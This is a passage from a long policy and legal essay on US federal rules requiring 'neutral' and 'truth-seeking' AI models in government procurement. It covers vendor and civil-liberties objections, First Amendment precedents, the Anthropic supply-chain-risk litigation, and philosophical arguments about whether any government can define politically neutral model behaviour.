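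One contracting officer might consider that answer balanced. Another, who has read the purpose section of Trump's order, might object to its mention of discrimination and send a notice. Under a later Democratic administration, a third might object to the blame it places on women's choices. All three could apply the same sentence without misquoting it.

Secret tests could produce a one-sided result even if every question were fair. For example, a model might be equally prone to both slants, giving a slanted answer to 10% of the questions that could reveal a left-wing slant and 10% of those that could reveal a right-wing one. If an agency tested it with 90 questions of the first kind and 10 of the second, the agency would find, on average, nine left-wing faults and one right-wing fault. An official who looked only at the totals would conclude that the model leaned heavily left.

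A vendor that could see the questions would notice the imbalance immediately. GSA's June draft would help the vendor once the government had taken action. But a vendor that fails a secret test might change its model to avoid such action, without learning that the test was unbalanced.

Officials could be selective in the same way about which complaints they pursue. If they pursued complaints about progressive answers and ignored those about conservative ones, their enforcement would be partisan even though the contract was not. Detecting this would require records of both dismissed and pursued complaints, and neither OMB's memo nor the Energy Department's clause requires anyone to publish such records.

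### Objections from industry and civil liberties groups

Companies that sell to the government have little reason to dispute DEI. In its comments on the June draft, the Business Software Alliance says its core goal, faster federal adoption of AI, aligns with the administration's. But it argues that "nonpartisan" and "neutral" are too unclear for engineers to turn into technical measures, and that a company can't design a product to pass a test it isn't allowed to see. It wants agencies to use published, widely accepted benchmarks.

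The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents federal contractors, makes a similar complaint. It calls the terms "inherently subjective" and expects contracting officers to enforce them inconsistently. It also points out that many sellers don't build models. A company that adapts another firm's model for an agency controls the system prompt and the reference documents, but not the training. It could follow every configuration instruction and still owe decommissioning costs for a slant in the underlying model.

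Both groups have a financial interest in weaker duties, and both ask GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. Their criticism of the wording could still be correct. Neither objects to the goal of neutrality, so it is hard to dismiss their complaint about vagueness as a defence of DEI.

The alliance's argument that GSA's bias requirement contradicts the neutrality principle is more doubtful. GSA requires contractors to keep improving how they detect and reduce bias, while the alliance thinks the neutrality principle may forbid them to filter outputs. A contractor can satisfy both by correcting a slant without introducing another. Proving that it has done so is difficult because the correction is itself deliberate. The bias requirement does at least counter the order's incentive not to look for slant.

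The alliance also objects to liability under the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss. The falsehood must be material, meaning it could affect the decision to pay, and the Energy Department's clause describes compliance with the principles as a condition of payment. A vendor that knew of an uncorrected slant and still sent invoices might therefore face a fraud case as well as a cancelled contract. Private whistleblowers can bring such cases on the government's behalf, so a complaint about a model's politics could reach court even if the agency was satisfied with the model. It would be hard to prove that a vendor knew its model breached such a vague standard, but the cost of defending a case may still make vendors cautious.

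The civil liberties groups go further and want GSA to remove the neutrality and truth-seeking requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) describes comments it filed on 3 August with the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn. The coalition credits GSA with substantial improvements, including better privacy safeguards, but warns that undefined principles combined with government benchmarks leave room for "political weaponization". It expects developers to feel pressure to change their models to suit whichever administration is in office.

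In April, the coalition argued that GSA could not demand unbiased AI while naming disfavoured viewpoints. GSA has since removed the reference to DEI, and the coalition's remaining objections, as EPIC summarises them, are to vagueness and discretion. These are better arguments than the charge of contradiction because they apply equally to a future president who wants to punish conservative answers. But they depend on a prediction of abuse, and GSA's new notice and disclosure requirements make at least some kinds of abuse harder.

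### What limits officials' discretion

The Energy Department's clause has the most useful limits. It covers only bias that is "systematic" and instances of it that are "material". One odd answer about voter identification would not normally meet that standard. An official would need to show a pattern, which a contractor could check by rerunning the prompts. The department must also act "reasonably" when it finds a breach, so a contractor could challenge a finding based on a handful of selected answers.

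Vendors have some latitude over what they disclose. Vought repeats the order's protection for model weights and tells agencies to remember that a reseller knows less about a model than its developer does. Crowell & Moring note that GSA's June draft expressly protects source code, weights and trade secrets. These provisions restrict what officials can ask for but don't affect how they judge the answers.

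The period to cure is a stronger protection if it is long enough. GSA's June draft doesn't specify a length, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggests 30 or 60 days. The Pentagon's 15 business days would be enough to change a system prompt or explain an answer, but rarely enough to retrain a model, especially for a contractor that has to persuade another firm to do it. The deadline is for a response, though, so a contractor might meet it by proposing a plan.

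OMB's memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after Vought issued it, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Its expiry would not by itself end the policy, because the order has no expiry date, contracts signed before then will keep their terms unless the parties change them, and the Energy Department's letter stays in force until the department cancels or replaces it. Trump is still due to be in office on that date, so his own OMB director could extend the memo.

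A contractor can also challenge a termination before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge would have to decide what "neutral" means in the contract. Few vendors would want to litigate against a major customer, and a ruling could take years. By then the agency would probably be using a different model.

### Enforcement so far

When GSA published the June draft, it had not decided whether to adopt the draft as a formal rule or as a "deviation", a departure from the standard regulations that an agency can make more quickly. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) describes the draft as a proposal, with comments due by 3 August. The draft left each contracting officer to fill in the cap on decommissioning costs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that this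 would prevent companies from judging that risk when they prepared their bids.

The Business Software Alliance and EPIC object to what could happen under the neutrality terms. Neither cites a contract that an agency ended, or a model that a developer changed, because of the neutrality principle.

The lack of a cited case doesn't show that officials have applied the rule fairly. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Pentagon issued its templates only in October. Disputes resolved by a correction during the cure period may never become public.

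Changes to models are even harder to attribute to the order. Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness four months after Trump signed the order, and the prospect of federal contracts may have encouraged the company to publish it. But customers had been complaining about slanted chatbots for years, and a company might want a more balanced product to satisfy them. A written notice from a contracting officer would be much better evidence, because it would show which answer the official considered dogma and what the vendor did next.

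## Is the standard viewpoint discrimination under the First Amendment?

A vendor that loses a contract over a slanted model could argue that the neutrality principle violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts call it viewpoint discrimination when the government treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. For example, a city discriminates by viewpoint if it lets opponents of a war march but denies the war's supporters a permit. Judges almost always strike down rules that discriminate by viewpoint.

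The government has much more freedom when it speaks or buys for itself than when it regulates private speech. A health department can print posters against smoking without printing any in favour, and it can reject a designer's draft that makes cigarettes look glamorous. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, applies this distinction to Trump's order, arguing that the government can't pass laws against certain types of speech but may send a message through its spending.

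A partisan rule can therefore be lawful, so critics who prove that "such as DEI" favours one side might still lose in court. Conversely, a rule that made government suppliers remove all political content from everything they sell would treat both parties alike but would probably be unconstitutional.

Alan Rozenshtein writes in Lawfare that the First Amendment likely protects AI models' output, either as the developer's speech or as speech users have a right to receive. If so, a court would have to decide whether the government is choosing a product or using its money to control what companies tell everyone else.

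### What the government may fund

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court considered a federal programme that paid clinics for family planning. The health department had barred the clinics from using the money to counsel patients about abortion, refer them for abortions or promote abortion. Clinics and doctors sued, arguing that the government was suppressing one side of a debate. They lost 5–4. The majority held that the government may pay for one activity without paying for the alternative. The rules restricted only the funded project, so a clinic could still discuss abortion in work that it funded with other money and kept physically and financially separate.

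If a company sells the same chatbot to the Labor Department and to the public, the department could probably insist under *Rust* that its own copy never recommend diversity targets. A later administration could probably insist on the opposite. The company could still sell the public a version that gave different advice. It could object to the expense of maintaining two versions, but the Court upheld the rules in *Rust* even though separation was expensive for the clinics.

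*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) concerned vaguer terms. After a public outcry over photographs that federal arts grants had supported, Congress told the endowment to consider "general standards of decency and respect" for Americans' diverse beliefs. The performance artist Karen Finley and three others challenged the provision, but the Court upheld it 8–1, mainly because Congress had only told officials to consider those standards and had not forbidden them to fund any particular view. The majority also tolerated more vagueness than it would have in a criminal law, because the government was acting as a patron. But it warned that the case would be different if officials used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

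*Finley* makes it harder for the company to win by arguing that "neutral" is undefined. It is less useful to the government in defending the DEI example, because Trump's principles are mandatory and his example names a disfavoured set of ideas. The company's argument would be strongest if contracting officers penalized progressive answers but ignored equally slanted conservative ones, the kind of penalty the *Finley* majority warned about.

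### What the government may not demand or punish

The University of Virginia used a student activities fund to pay printers for student groups' publications, but refused to pay for a Christian magazine called *Wide Awake* because it promoted religious belief. In *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia* (1995), the Court ruled 5–4 that this was viewpoint discrimination. The university had set out to support many private speakers rather than hire students to deliver its own message, and it then excluded one perspective.

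That reasoning gives little support to a company whose chatbot answers questions about benefits on the Labor Department's website, because that chatbot speaks for the department. *Rosenberger* would support a company's challenge more if the government gave students vouchers for any chatbot except "woke" ones. A chatbot that helps the department's staff with research is a less obvious case. Nobody would mistake its answers for official policy, but the department is still buying a tool for its own work, and a court would probably let it choose which one.

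*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) is more useful to the company. Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court struck down the condition 6–2. The majority reasoned that a group can't profess a belief when it spends federal money and then contradict it when it spends private money. The government may define the programme it pays for but may not use the funding to control what recipients say outside it.

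Trump's order does not make companies denounce DEI or change what they sell to the public. But if a company can build only one model, any change it makes for the Labor Department will reach every other customer, and the government would in practice be shaping speech it isn't paying for. A judge might still consider the order decisively different from the prostitution pledge, because the pledge covered the whole organisation by its terms, while the order's spillover would come from the economics of building models.

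In the last of these cases, *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held 7–2 that the First Amendment protects government contractors from retaliation for their speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and often criticised its commissioners, who eventually voted to end his contract. Judges in such cases must weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interests as a customer, as they do for public employees. The Court left open whether a bidder with no existing contract has the same protection.

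Under *Umbehr*, the Labor Department couldn't cancel a chatbot contract just because the company's chief executive had criticised the president's immigration policy, even if the contract had a neutrality clause. A case would be harder to judge if an official cited the public chatbot's answers as proof that the department's copy was slanted. If both run on the same model, those answers are relevant evidence, but the official might also be using them as an excuse to punish what the company tells the public.

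### Can a vendor build a separate government version?

Rozenshtein concludes that the order is probably constitutional because it "falls squarely on the *Rust* side of the line". He treats the two principles as product specifications, since they apply only to the models the government buys.

In July 2025, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of the major AI companies, urging them to resist the order. He called it unconstitutional to use political power to change what chatbots say, and warned that companies would have a financial reason to avoid answers that might upset the administration. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told TechCrunch that month that the order was clearly intended as viewpoint discrimination, because the government had just signed a contract for Grok despite its "MechaHitler" episode.

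Lemley's example is good evidence of a double standard, but a partisan motive is not enough to defeat the order if the government is only choosing what to buy. Lemley would also need to show that the order burdens speech outside the contract. Markey's point about financial pressure is an argument that it does, and it is strongest if companies cannot keep the government's model separate from everyone else's.

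Rozenshtein accepts that the best objection to his view is that a developer could find it infeasible to maintain two foundation models, so the government's specifications would effectively force it to change its public product. He replies that the order, as he reads it, is aimed at post-training, and that developers can post-train one base model differently for different customers. He considers this more feasible than maintaining two foundation models, "although still not trivial". He also thinks a vendor can comply through disclosure, without changing the model.

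At least one company already had a separate government version when Trump signed the "woke AI" order. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic has supplied to national security users since March 2025. These models have fewer usage restrictions than the commercial version, and their monitoring system cannot block a response. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

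These differences concern what the model will do and who monitors it, not how it discusses affirmative action. But changing how a model discusses politics may be even easier. Instructing a model to stay neutral worked in the Westwood study, and a vendor could add that instruction to the Labor Department's system prompt without changing the public version.

GSA's June draft clause weakens Rozenshtein's case, however, because it covers the choice of training data and lacks the exception for visible judgments. A vendor that had chosen its pre-training text partly for political reasons might need a new base model to comply, rather than just a new system prompt. Few companies would pay for a new base model for a single customer. Most would either change the public model too or stop selling to the government.

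Rozenshtein therefore has the better argument about the order as written, at least for large developers. Markey's position is stronger against a contract term that a company can meet only by rebuilding its model. A company that could easily make a second version but prefers to sell only one would have a weak case, because it would be choosing to change its public product.

### Rulings on other anti-DEI conditions

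Courts have divided over the administration's other attempts to attach anti-DEI conditions to federal money, partly because the conditions differ.

In April 2025 Judge Matthew Kennelly in Chicago stopped the Labor Department from requiring Chicago Women in Trades, which prepares women for construction jobs, to certify that it ran no DEI programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. The certification covered everything the group did, including work it paid for itself, and the government had not made clear which programmes it considered illegal. Kennelly thought the condition probably violated the First Amendment for much the same reason the prostitution pledge did.

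A Rhode Island case is closer to the wording of the AI order. The National Endowment for the Arts planned to consider whether grant applications promoted "gender ideology", as Trump had defined it in Executive Order 14168. In September 2025 Judge William Smith ruled that this was viewpoint discrimination. The endowment was supporting artists' own expression and, unlike in *Finley*, it had singled out one view for disfavour.

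The government has done better when it tied a condition to conduct that is already illegal. In February 2025 Judge Adam Abelson blocked a certification requirement like the one in the Chicago case, but a federal appeals court threw out his injunction a year later. The appeals court reasoned that contractors have no right to break anti-discrimination law, so a promise to obey it does not restrict protected speech. Abelson applied similar reasoning in October 2026, when he declined to block the newer order on "racially discriminatory DEI activities".

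None of these rulings settles whether the AI order violates the First Amendment. The government can't defend the neutrality principle as a mere promise to obey existing law, since no law forbids a chatbot from endorsing the idea of systemic racism. But an agency buying software for its own staff has a better claim to choose the content than an endowment supporting independent artists.

Nobody appears to have sued over Executive Order 14319 itself. Section 5 states that the order creates no enforceable rights, but a company could still bring a constitutional claim. However, it would be suing a customer it wants to keep, over terms that agencies are still drafting, and without a cancelled contract it might struggle to show that the order had harmed it. Civil liberties groups have so far mainly used public comments to try to change the contract clause.

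### The Anthropic dispute

Courts have considered one case in which Trump called an AI company "woke" and ordered agencies to stop using its product. The case arose from limits on military use, not from the neutrality principle.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the day before the deadline.

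Trump responded on social media about an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon formalised the designation in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

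On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had failed to give the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She thought the balancing test from *Umbehr* did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending its own contracts, but that Anthropic would win under it too. She accepted that the Pentagon is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Having found retaliation, she did not decide whether the government had also committed viewpoint discrimination.

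A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, concluding that Hegseth had acted because the negotiations failed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

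The two courts interpreted different statutes and disagreed about why the government acted. Lin relied heavily on the officials' words, including the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also pointed out that, just after designating Anthropic a danger to national security, the Pentagon told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court's explanation is plausible too, since the officials acted only after Anthropic refused their terms, and Amodei had been writing about AI safety for years without losing a contract. The timing fits both accounts because Anthropic refused the terms and publicly criticised them in the same week.

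Lin's ruling remains in force against one designation, but the other still restricts defence contractors, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

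### How officials used the "woke" label

In his post, Trump applied "woke" to a company that had defied him over weapons and surveillance. The post didn't concern diversity, race, gender or slant in Claude's answers. Opposition to mass surveillance isn't distinctively left-wing either, since many libertarians share it. If the president uses the word for anyone who opposes him in a dispute, a contracting officer may struggle to limit "ideological dogmas" to slanted answers. This supports the critics' concern about how officials will apply the neutrality principle.

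The response of other agencies also supports this. Lin reports that GSA immediately suspended Claude on its AI platform, and that the Treasury, the State Department and several others soon began ending their use of it. Few of them were involved in the dispute over autonomous weapons, and they acted on the president's instruction without first assessing the product themselves.

But the episode is not an example of partisan enforcement of the neutrality principle. Neither court based its decision on whether Claude was politically neutral, and the government had kept buying Claude after Trump signed the AI order. In August 2025, a month after the signing, GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance,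 apart from the dispute over restrictions.

The dispute also shows that officials have ways to exclude a company other than the neutrality principle. Under GSA's June draft, a vendor accused of slant would get written notice and time to correct the fault before it owed decommissioning costs. Anthropic got neither before Trump and Hegseth announced its exclusion. The small number of known neutrality disputes is therefore weak evidence about whether officials have treated AI companies impartially.

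The government's legal argument did resemble the order's ban on encoding judgments. Its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". The appeals court accepted that a developer's restrictions could be a security risk if the developer enforced them through training. The judges were concerned about a model refusing to perform a military task, not about one giving a left-leaning answer on affirmative action. Still, an official might try to present a complaint about ideology as one about reliability, and under a supply-chain law the vendor would have less chance to fix the problem first.

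In comments published by EFF, the Center for Democracy and Technology and its allies describe the AI order and the action against Anthropic as parts of a "concerted effort" to use federal contracts for political ends. There is little evidence of a single plan, but a week after Trump's post, GSA put both issues into one clause of its March draft, which required neutrality and gave the government a licence to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose".

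Rozenshtein, who thinks the order is probably constitutional, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two positions are compatible because he had warned in 2025 that the order's merits depended on the government following its text and not using procurement as "a cudgel" against companies it considered too left-wing.

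## Can any government define neutral model behaviour without taking sides?

A defender of the order could concede that it takes a side but argue that no government can define neutral behaviour for a language model without doing so. If that is right, critics are blaming Trump for failing at something nobody could do. Political philosophers have long argued over the similar question of whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' beliefs about how to live.

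### Neutral reasons, neutral effects and neutral treatment

In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten divides policymaking into the intention behind a policy, the policy itself and its effects. Philosophers have proposed a standard of neutrality for each.

Neutrality of justification concerns the intention behind a policy. A state violates it when its basic reason for the policy is a judgment that some way of life is better or worse than others. John Rawls and Charles Larmore both defend versions of this standard. According to *Illusions of Difference?* (Young, 2002), Larmore expects reasonable people to keep disagreeing about what a good life is, though he doesn't claim that nobody can know. He therefore wants the state to justify its basic principles by appealing to beliefs they share. He gives up on equal effects because he considers them unobtainable.

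Under this standard, a government could tell its chatbots to stay out of the abortion debate because public services are for everyone, but not because it thinks one side is wicked. The purpose section of Trump's order fails this standard because he justifies the order partly by calling DEI destructive. Another president could impose the same duties for a different reason and meet the standard.

Patten thinks this standard is too lenient. Legislators might establish the majority's church because they expect this to make citizens respect the state more, while having no opinion on whether its teachings are true. The policy plainly favours one religion, even though their reason for it doesn't favour any. In the same way, a government might make federal chatbots put the majority party's view first so that more people trust the chatbots.

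Under neutrality of effects, a policy must not make one way of life more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, unless the state offsets the difference. Patten, drawing on Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), objects that hardly any policy would pass. Even basic freedoms would fail, because "boring and unpopular ways of life" lose followers when people are free to leave. A rule requiring truthful models would fail too. If a model describes vaccine safety accurately, the anti-vaccine movement will probably lose some supporters, and no sensible government would compensate the movement for that loss.

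Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which requires the policy itself to help or hinder rival views to the same degree, whatever happens afterwards. A state treats two ways of life unequally if it taxes the goods used in one at 15% and those used in the other at 25%, even if the difference changes nobody's behaviour. A council that opens a field to every team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if the town has too few cricketers for a game.

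For language models, equal treatment would mean putting equal effort into opposing requests, as in Anthropic's paired prompts, even if readers found one answer more convincing. The order's neutrality principle is close to this standard, except that its only example of a dogma is DEI. The ban covers every dogma, but the example helps officials recognise only one, which is a mild form of unequal treatment.

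Some philosophers reject even this standard. De Vries (2020) argues that states can't avoid giving unequal advantages to different ways of life, and that policies meant to equalize these advantages fail to respect citizens as moral equals. Tahzib (2019) sees less need to choose a single standard, treating neutrality as a plural idea that covers consequences, justifications and intentions, so a policy could be neutral in one respect and partisan in another.

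Philosophers devised these standards for disagreements about how to live, such as those between religions. None of them requires a state to be neutral about whether vaccines cause autism. A rule for chatbots has to cover disagreements about facts as well as values, and someone has to decide which kind each disagreement is.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Some of their reasons are technical. People with opinions produce the training text and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer because its answers vary. Their other reasons would apply even to a system with no technical flaws. A moderate answer is itself a political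 position, silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares.

A government that writes a neutrality rule faces a more specific version of the problem:

1. Someone must choose the baseline from which departures count as bias.
2. Someone must decide which questions are contested and which are settled.
3. Someone must decide which positions on a contested question deserve a hearing.
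4. Each of these decisions favours some political views over others.
5. Therefore no government can define neutral model behaviour without taking sides.

### Choosing the baseline

An accusation of bias implies that some other behaviour would have been unbiased. Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models*, argue that some technologies have an obvious candidate for unbiased behaviour but language models don't. An internet provider can pass on every packet of data regardless of its content. A search engine has to rank pages, so a perfectly neutral one would be "perfectly useless". Neutrality is even harder to define for a chatbot, because it composes its answers instead of selecting from existing pages.

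Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that removing a developer's instructions would not make a model neutral, although people who object to those instructions often assume it would. The uninstructed model also results from choices about what text to collect, how to train on it and which answers to reward. They conclude that a system's goals must be "chosen, not found". Even a developer that aims for political balance must choose what balance means. A model could express each view as often as the public holds it, argue for whichever view the user requests, or describe the range of reasonable opinion, and these can be incompatible.

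Staying silent can also favour one side. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) repeats an example about a father whose two children are quarrelling. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. If he helps both equally, the older child still wins, and the younger one may doubt that this is neutral. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a local referendum leaves the better-funded campaign with its advantage.

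The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose argument Iwasa defends, held that there are always several baselines for judging neutrality, that they lead to conflicting verdicts, and that reason gives no ground for preferring one. Raz gave the example of a country that stays out of a foreign war but could supply goods that one side lacks. Either supplying or withholding the goods could count as taking sides. Wojciech Sadurski replied that whether the country is neutral depends on what the warring parties could rationally expect from it. Iwasa answers that expectations depend on people's assumptions. Chatbot users' expectations differ in the same way. One person who asks about rent control expects to hear what most economists think, while another expects the case for tenants and the case for landlords.

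The problem is less serious for a government than for a company selling one chatbot worldwide, because agencies often buy models for particular jobs. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that a workable baseline is easier to find for more specific applications. A chatbot that tells veterans which benefits they can claim should match the law on benefits, and an official can test this without a theory of neutrality. But agencies also buy general-purpose assistants for their staff, and Trump's order covers those too.

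### Deciding which questions are settled

Most people want a model to be balanced on contested questions and direct on settled ones, such as whether the Holocaust happened. But any rule based on this distinction needs a way to decide which questions are contested, and whoever decides has a great deal of power over what counts as neutral.

Philosophers of education have worked on this problem because teachers face it every day. A teacher can endorse one answer, which these philosophers call directive teaching, or present several and stay neutral. In 2008 Michael Hand defended the epistemic criterion for choosing between the two, under which a teacher should treat a question as open only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason and evidence. In *Revisited* (2025), he surveys the objections and still defends the criterion.

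An alternative is to count how many people disagree, which is roughly how the LessWrong essay's rule for excluding "fringe" questions worked. An official can apply such a criterion by reading polls, without judging who is right.

However, the official still has to decide how much public disagreement makes a question open. At a threshold of 1%, Holocaust denial might qualify as one side of a debate, while at 45% a model could treat the views of a large minority as errors. A public-disagreement criterion also gives parties a reason to deny established facts, since a party can turn a fact into an open question by persuading enough of its supporters to reject it.

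The epistemic criterion avoids that problem but requires someone to judge the evidence, usually by relying on experts, who can treat a question as settled too early. In 2020 many scientists dismissed the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and for several months Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the virus. Several US agencies have since judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, though with limited confidence. A model that followed the apparent consensus in 2020 would have treated an open question as settled.

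The two criteria differ most when experts agree but much of the public disagrees with them. The philosopher Emily Robertson calls such cases "expert-public disagreements" and distinguishes them from full controversies, according to a summary on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. The category is useful, but it doesn't determine how a model should answer.

Some philosophers have tried to narrow the epistemic criterion. In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) defends it for "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments. Others would apply it only within limits that politically reasonable citizens can accept. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) objects that this compromise either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. The compromise would also require a government to decide which citizens are politically reasonable.

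### Climate change, the 2020 election and the definition of sex

Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human emissions are warming the planet. Under the epistemic criterion, a model should say so plainly. This would contradict the views of a sizeable minority of Americans, most of them on the right, and the administration's beliefs as the Brennan Center describes them. Under a public-disagreement criterion, the model might present the cause of warming as an open question. This would help people who want to cast doubt on the science, and it would mislead users who want to know what the evidence supports.

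Neither criterion would settle climate policy. People who accept the science still disagree about whether to tax carbon, because they differ over how much present workers should give up for future generations. A topic like climate change therefore contains both settled and open claims, and the official has to classify each one.

The dispute over the 2020 presidential election is more purely factual. Joe Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232, and courts rejected dozens of challenges. On that evidence, a model should answer that Biden won. But Trump, who signed the order, has never accepted the result, and the officials who enforce the order work for him. Polls have repeatedly found that most Republicans doubt the result too. If a model called it disputed for that reason, it would give Trump's claim more credibility than the evidence supports.

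The problem arises with both parties. After the 2016 election, polls found that many Democrats believed Russia had altered the vote count, although investigators found no evidence of this. Under a criterion based on public disagreement, whether Russia had altered the count would also have been an open question.

The definition of sex is harder because the disagreement is only partly about evidence, so more research on reproductive cells won't resolve it. Both sides generally accept that human reproduction involves eggs and sperm and that some people have intersex conditions. They mostly disagree about whether the word "woman" should follow reproductive biology or gender identity, and about which of these should decide who may be held in a women's prison or enter a women's race.

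A supporter of the epistemic criterion could therefore conclude that the biology is settled but the classification is open. This apparent compromise contradicts Executive Order 14168, in which Trump treats his definition as beyond dispute. It also contradicts many supporters of transgender rights, who think it is disrespectful to treat a trans woman's identity as a topic for debate. A model that presents both views is therefore treating as open a question that both sides consider closed.

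Hand applies the epistemic criterion to moral claims as well as factual ones, so a government that adopted it would have to rule on whether each side's moral view is contrary to reason. Officials couldn't avoid this by confining themselves to facts.

If the criterion were public disagreement, the question would also count as open, but only for now. Fifty years ago, hardly any Americans would have questioned Trump's definition, so a model following the same criterion would have stated it as fact. Neutral behaviour would therefore depend on which campaigns had already changed people's minds.

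Sometimes the model can't present both views. If a user asks it to summarise a news story about a transgender swimmer, it has to choose a pronoun or repeat the swimmer's name in every sentence, which readers on both sides would notice and might reasonably question.

### When truthfulness and neutrality conflict

Trump's order requires models to be both truthful and neutral, but it has no rule for when these duties conflict. Suppose a federal employee asks a model who won the 2020 election. The truth-seeking principle requires historical accuracy, which supports the answer "Biden". But if an official takes "nonpartisan" to mean giving equal weight to what each party believes, that answer breaches the neutrality principle.

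Defenders can reply that a fact isn't an ideological judgment, so an accurate answer can't be partisan. This is the most sensible reading of the order, and it fits the philosophical accounts, which don't require neutrality between truth and error. It removes the conflict whenever the official and the model agree on the facts. Fisher and colleagues give another reason to prefer this reading. The quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a developer that pursues neutrality may have to include worse sources and make its model less reliable.

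Under this reading, though, an official can use the truth-seeking principle to enforce their own politics. An official who follows Executive Order 14168 could treat its definition of sex as fact and find a model untruthful for presenting that definition as contested. The model would then need the neutrality principle to protect it from a bad reading of "truthful", whereas in the election case the risk to a truthful model was a bad reading of "nonpartisan".

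Writing in Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein says he thinks the truth-seeking principle is mostly sound but finds the word "objective" unhelpful. He would prefer to ask whether a model's claims are verifiable and its sources clear. An official could then check that the model had reported the certified election result and cited its source, without personally judging the result. This test works much less well for the word "woman", because evidence of how some people use a word doesn't establish how everyone should use it.

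Larmore's method offers another way to limit the conflict. He wants people who disagree to respond by "retreating to neutral ground, to the beliefs they still share". They can then use those beliefs to settle the dispute or get round it. A model could report that Congress certified Biden's victory, that courts rejected the challenges and that Trump still disputes the result, all of which both sides can accept. But a user who asks who won should also get an answer, and any direct answer goes beyond what both sides accept.

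### Deciding which positions deserve a hearing

Even when everyone agrees that a question is contested, a model has to select which positions to present as the sides. On abortion, it could present a ban on the procedure and legal access until birth, though many Americans support neither. It could add allowing abortion only early in pregnancy, leaving the decision to the states, and prosecuting women who end their pregnancies. Each addition makes the answer longer and changes which position looks moderate.

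Iwasa uses arithmetic to show why adding positions makes neutrality harder. Suppose two people want amounts of a public good that he scores as –4 and 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is equally far from both. If a third person wants 1, supplying 1 satisfies that person fully, and no other amount is equally far from all three. The state could make the distances nearly equal by supplying 1,000, but nobody wants that. A chatbot that refused every political question would be neutral in much the same way.

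Fisher and colleagues discuss a more useful approach called reasonable pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable viewpoints. They take the term from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. They acknowledge that people will dispute what is reasonable, that no answer can include every perspective, and that giving weak and strong positions equal space can mislead users about how credible each is.

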